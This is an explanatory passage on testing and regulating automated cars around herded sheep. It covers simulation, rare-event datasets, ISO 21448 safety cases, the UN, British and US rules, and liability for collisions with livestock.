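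Live sheep get used to a test car. By the tenth quiet approach in a morning, the flock may ignore it, so later runs reveal less about how animals that have never met one would react. It would also be wrong to use a live animal to stage the encounters that matter most, such as a lamb asleep in front of the wheel. A sensible programme would use real flocks for calm approaches, with a safety driver, and dummies wherever a failure would injure an animal.

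### How real a simulated sheep has to be

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including the dangerous ones. The simulated sheep need to be more or less realistic depending on which part of the software is under test.

The simulator can test planning alone by giving the planner the animals' positions instead of images, so only their movement has to be realistic. *Solving the shepherding problem* (Strömbom et al., 2014) describes a simple model of herded sheep. Each sheep moves away from a nearby dog and towards the centre of its nearest neighbours, but keeps a small distance from every other sheep. The simulated movement resembles that of a real flock and dog in an open field. To model a lane, a developer would have to add hedges, ditches and the car, then check the result against recordings, because sheep that cannot spread out may behave quite differently.

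To test perception, the simulator has to produce what each sensor would record. Simulated lidar data mainly needs the right shapes, whereas simulated camera images also need wool, mud, shadow and low sun. The little evidence about simulated animals is encouraging. Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018) trained a kangaroo detector on synthetic depth images, which record distance but not fur or colour. They generated 17,000 of these images. The detector's average precision was 92 per cent, measured only on synthetic test images. It also worked on real recordings without further training.

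*Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding computer-generated deer to the training data of a network that identifies animals in wildlife photographs considerably reduced its errors on real deer. The gain was largest when the simulated deer varied widely in pose, lighting and appearance, which suggests that many different but imperfect sheep would be more useful for training than copies of one perfect sheep. But both studies used simulation for training. A simulated animal that is good enough to train a detector may still be unsuitable for testing one, since a flaw in it could make the test too easy.

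One way to check a simulator is to stage some encounters with real sheep, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the results. If the car passes or fails the same way in all of 20 pairs, the exact form of the rule of three still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, for disagreement in up to 14 per cent of cases. A million clean simulated runs would not lower that figure, because it depends on the number of real encounters.

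The mix of scenes matters just as much. The overall failure rate is

failure rate = Σ *w*ₛ *f*ₛ

where *w*ₛ is the share of real encounters that are of type *s*, and *f*ₛ is the failure rate in that type. Suppose the car fails once in 10,000 daylight encounters and once in 200 at dusk. If a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, the total is about 0.6 per 1,000, and the car meets the target. If it is three-tenths, the total is 1.6 per 1,000 and the car misses it. The simulator can estimate both failure rates, but somebody has to count real flocks to find the shares.

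In February 2026, Waymo presented a newer kind of simulator, its World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive scenes, and it produces matching camera and lidar data. One of Waymo's examples is an elephant standing in the road. Developers don't have to model every animal by hand, so they could presumably request a scene with sixty sheep and a herder, then vary it.

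The weakness is that a generated flock reflects what the network learned from its training recordings. If those contain few herds, the sheep may look realistic but not move like real sheep. The ditch is harder to simulate because recordings of the lane show level grass beside the tarmac. The generated verge would probably be level too, so a simulated car that pulled on to it would stay upright and pass the test.

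### Collections of rare events

Public datasets of rare events let outsiders compare systems on real recordings. CODA, which Li, Chen and colleagues published in 2022, has 1,500 driving scenes from earlier datasets, with about four unusual objects per scene and more than 30 categories of object overall. Detectors are scored on recall, the share of these objects they find, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely their boxes must fit. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored no more than 12.8 per cent. Current software probably does better, since that result predates most detectors that accept text prompts, but it shows that a detector can do well on common objects and still do poorly on rare ones.

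*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's dataset of rare driving situations, tests where a model would drive the car. It contains 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving. The categories include roadworks, foreign objects on the road and special vehicles, but not livestock. Human raters score several possible paths for a scene from 0 to 10. A model's path receives the score of the nearest rated path if it is close enough to it, and a lower score the further away it is.

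*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this set with a score of 7.99. On a separate validation set, an earlier stage of the same model scored 8.12, while the path the recorded car took scored 8.13. Software therefore nearly matches expert driving on this measure, but this reflects the limits of the measure as much as the ability of the software.

The test's definition of "close enough" is generous for a narrow lane. At 60 km/h, a path can be 1 m to the side of the rated one after three seconds and still get the full score, but in the example lane that could put a wheel over the ditch. The recordings also can't react to the model. If it plans to creep forward, the sheep in the video still move as they did on the day, so the test can't show whether the flock would have panicked. The sample is also small. Even if 40 of the recordings showed herds and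 a model handled them all, its failure rate could still be over 7 per cent.

### The herd in ISO 21448

Since developers cannot prove safety directly, they also have to reason about how the car could fail. The main guide is ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that occurs when every part is working as its designers intended, such as when a car with fully working sensors drives into a hidden ditch. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor.

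The standard calls a weakness of this kind a functional insufficiency. It can be in the specification, for example if this omits the rule that a gap in a herded flock is not free space, or in performance, for example if a detector can't distinguish a sleeping lamb from the road. A triggering condition is the feature of a scene that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. The detector may work for years before it encounters such a condition, for example a lamb lying on pale tarmac at dusk.

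ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A developer reduces the known hazardous ones, such as sheep across the whole lane, by redesigning the system, restricting where it drives, or testing until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because the developer has to go looking for them. They might include a flock that follows a quad bike, or a guard llama that walks up to the car.

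An old statistical result gives a rough idea of how many are left. Among the encounters recorded so far, count the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Then

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total encounters

A team can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often it will meet a kind of scene it has never recorded. If it has recorded 200 herds and 12 kinds of scene have each appeared only once, the estimate is 12 out of 200, or about 6 per cent of future encounters. The result depends on how finely the team sorts scenes into kinds, and many new kinds will be harmless. The estimate is still a good guard against declaring the list complete just because the last few herds were familiar.

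### What a safety case would have to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the lane might rest on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car enters every bend slowly enough to stop within its view | Logs of speed and measured view | Less grip than the car assumed |
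| It detects the near edge of any herd in time | Approaches to real animals of several species | A dark animal at dusk |
| It stays out of gaps while a herder holds the road | Staged and simulated flocks | A gesture that it misreads |
| It keeps its wheels on the tarmac | Surveyed edges, and errors measured behind flocks | A verge that has collapsed since the survey |
| The operator finds out about failures | Sensor records and reports from farmers | A lamb struck without any record |

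Suppose the developer allows each claim to fail in at most one encounter in 5,000. The total failure rate then cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, whether or not the failures are linked. Splitting the problem up means more trials, because showing 1 in 5,000 takes 15,000 trials without a failure for each claim, but the first claim can be tested without sheep. A car on country roads might pass two blind bends per kilometre, so it would complete 15,000 trials in 7,500 km. The developer can then keep the scarce real herds for the second and third claims, which can't be tested without them.

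An argument of this kind can look complete and still be wrong, because the people who write it choose its claims. The table omits a sixth claim, that drivers coming round the bend can see the stopped car, and a reviewer who knew the lane would notice the omission at once. Independent review by people who keep sheep would be inexpensive and probably more useful than another month of simulation.

The argument is harder to make for software that learned to drive from examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that it is hard to see how systems built on a single AI model reach a decision, which complicates accident investigations. For such systems, the second and third claims would have to rest almost entirely on observed behaviour.

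### The UN rules

The new UN rules rely mainly on the safety case. They come as two texts with matching technical requirements because two treaties govern vehicle rules. Under the 1958 treaty, countries approve types of vehicle and recognise one another's approvals. Under the 1998 treaty, countries agree on a technical rule and each puts it into national law.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the text under the 1998 Agreement, dates from 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three that abstained, Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. The regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country acts on it. Canada, for example, should update its standards "in the coming years", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*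 (2026).

UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 treaty, isn't in force as of December 2026. News reports in the summer described it as adopted, and the UN's vehicle forum did vote to adopt it, but the treaty requires a further step. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of those governments object.

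Under the draft rules, manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, test tools (including simulators) that meet credibility criteria, a data recorder, and continuous monitoring after release. UN News (2026) adds that the automated driver must perform at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with a pass mark. Approval will therefore not depend on a standard test with sheep. This leaves room to examine the real hazards of a particular lane, but a manufacturer that overlooks herds may still gain approval if its auditor overlooks them too.

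Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how new technology affects animals, proposed in May that the draft regulation count them as "other road users". Government experts replied that the draft already covered animals, because one annex describes their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether the proposal would require a car to respond to insects. That is a fair concern about a definition that applies throughout the regulation, though a minimum size would address it.

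The group agreed to return to the matter, and in July it received proposals for the guidance document that will accompany both texts. Under one, "other road user" would include children and animals, neither of which reliably follows traffic rules, and the safety case would have to allow for that (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). GlobalAutoRegs also describes a proposal to include animals among the things an ADS may meet in test scenarios, and another to list animals and children as safety-relevant objects, including any underneath the vehicle. That last wording would cover both the cat in San Francisco and a lamb beside a wheel. None of these proposals is in effect yet, because the vote on the guidance is due in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

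A draft passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain for themselves how they define the competent and careful driver, without treating any approach as better than another. For a road hidden by livestock, this matters more than the guidance's use of the word "animal", because a commuter who has never met a flock is a much easier standard to match than a farmer's neighbour. The explanation has to account for national differences, so an authority where sheep are common could reasonably insist on the neighbour as the standard.

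The drafters also removed text about where a vehicle chooses to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they postponed dealing with cases where that choice contributes to a collision before the vehicle has moved on. A collision with a car that has stopped just beyond a blind bend is one example. In September the United Kingdom also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

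The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, so approval there doesn't have to wait for the UN text. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, combine performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios.

### The British test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and circumstances its makers intend it for. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

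The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must prepare after consultation and lay before Parliament. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with them than without. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and plans to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, but until then Britain has no safety principle specific to herds.

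The second aim is an average over all roads, so a fleet could meet it by driving very well in London and badly on hill farms. The first aim offers more protection, if the statement applies it to each kind of place where a vehicle drives. The Highway Code's rules on animals would then supply much of the content. British courts can consider a breach of the Code when deciding whether someone drove properly, although a breach is not in itself an offence.

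### "Edge cases" in the American letter

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving and relies mainly on NHTSA's power to order recalls, such as those over floodwater, smoke and closed lanes. A letter of 8 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026) shows how the agency may use that power on unusual scenes. In it, NHTSA denies that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency calls this failing "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448, and summons developers to meetings within the month.

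The letter does not mention animals, and the two parts of its reasoning do not apply equally to livestock. One part is that any developer could foresee emergency scenes. A developer could foresee flocks in sheep country but not in central Phoenix, so whether this part applies to them depends on the operational design domain the company chose.

The other part is about harm. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause someone's death, and the letter notes that human drivers face fines or jail for it. Blocking a flock usually delays a farmer by ten minutes. NHTSA's power also concerns unreasonable risks to people, so dead sheep alone might not justify a recall, but a risk of hitting a herder or overturning a car with a passenger inside could. The letter's reasoning therefore supports requiring fleets to handle herds competently wherever they drive near them, but with less urgency than NHTSA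 attaches to fire engines.

Even for emergency scenes, the letter calls for action but contains no test. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that legislators have since introduced a bill that would impose emergency protocols and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA also began work on the first American performance standards, with a three-year, $5 million research programme, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). American law requires such standards to be objective, as NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* stresses. They will therefore probably look more like a repeatable track test than like the UN's safety case. Such a test could easily include a row of dummy sheep, but it would be poorly suited to checking whether a car responds correctly to a herder's nod.

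The agency is also rewriting its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed topics include emergency responders, work zones and remote assistance, but not animals. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so a farmers' union still has time to ask the agency to add animals.

### After a collision

In Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver to stop after an accident that injures a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The driver must give a name and address to anyone with good reason to ask, or else report the accident to the police as soon as practicable and within 24 hours. The duty covers any accident that occurs "owing to the presence of" the vehicle, so it may apply if a sheep breaks a leg while fleeing a car that never touched it. The British list does not include cats or ducks. New York's law covers horses, dogs, cats and cattle,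 and also requires drivers to try to get the animal treatment.

An automated car can only report a collision that it detects. A newborn lamb weighs about 5 kg and a large electric car about 2,000 kg. If the car hits the lamb at 10 km/h, it slows by about 0.025 km/h, which is far less than the jolt from a pothole. To detect such a collision, the operator would need short-range sensors, or a person who reviews the recording whenever an animal disappears close to the car. The operator would also have to exchange details with the farmer, because an empty taxi has no driver to do so.

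Liability for a collision with straying livestock varies widely between jurisdictions. In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 requires keepers to take reasonable care that their animals don't stray onto the road. On common land and in places where fencing isn't customary, such as the New Forest, an owner with the right to graze animals there isn't negligent merely for putting them out to graze. Keepers can sometimes be liable without fault. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses out of their field and one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three votes to two, although nobody had shown that they were careless.

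In Nevada, by contrast, the owner of domestic animals on open range has no duty to keep them off the highway and is not liable for a collision there. The owner can be liable only if they negligently let an animal onto a fenced-off road.

The sixty sheep in the lane are with their herder, so they are not straying. If an automated car hit them in Britain while driving itself, a 2018 law would make its insurer pay for harm to the farmer's animals as well as to people. The farmer wouldn't have to prove which part of the software had failed, but the insurer could pay less if the herder was partly to blame.
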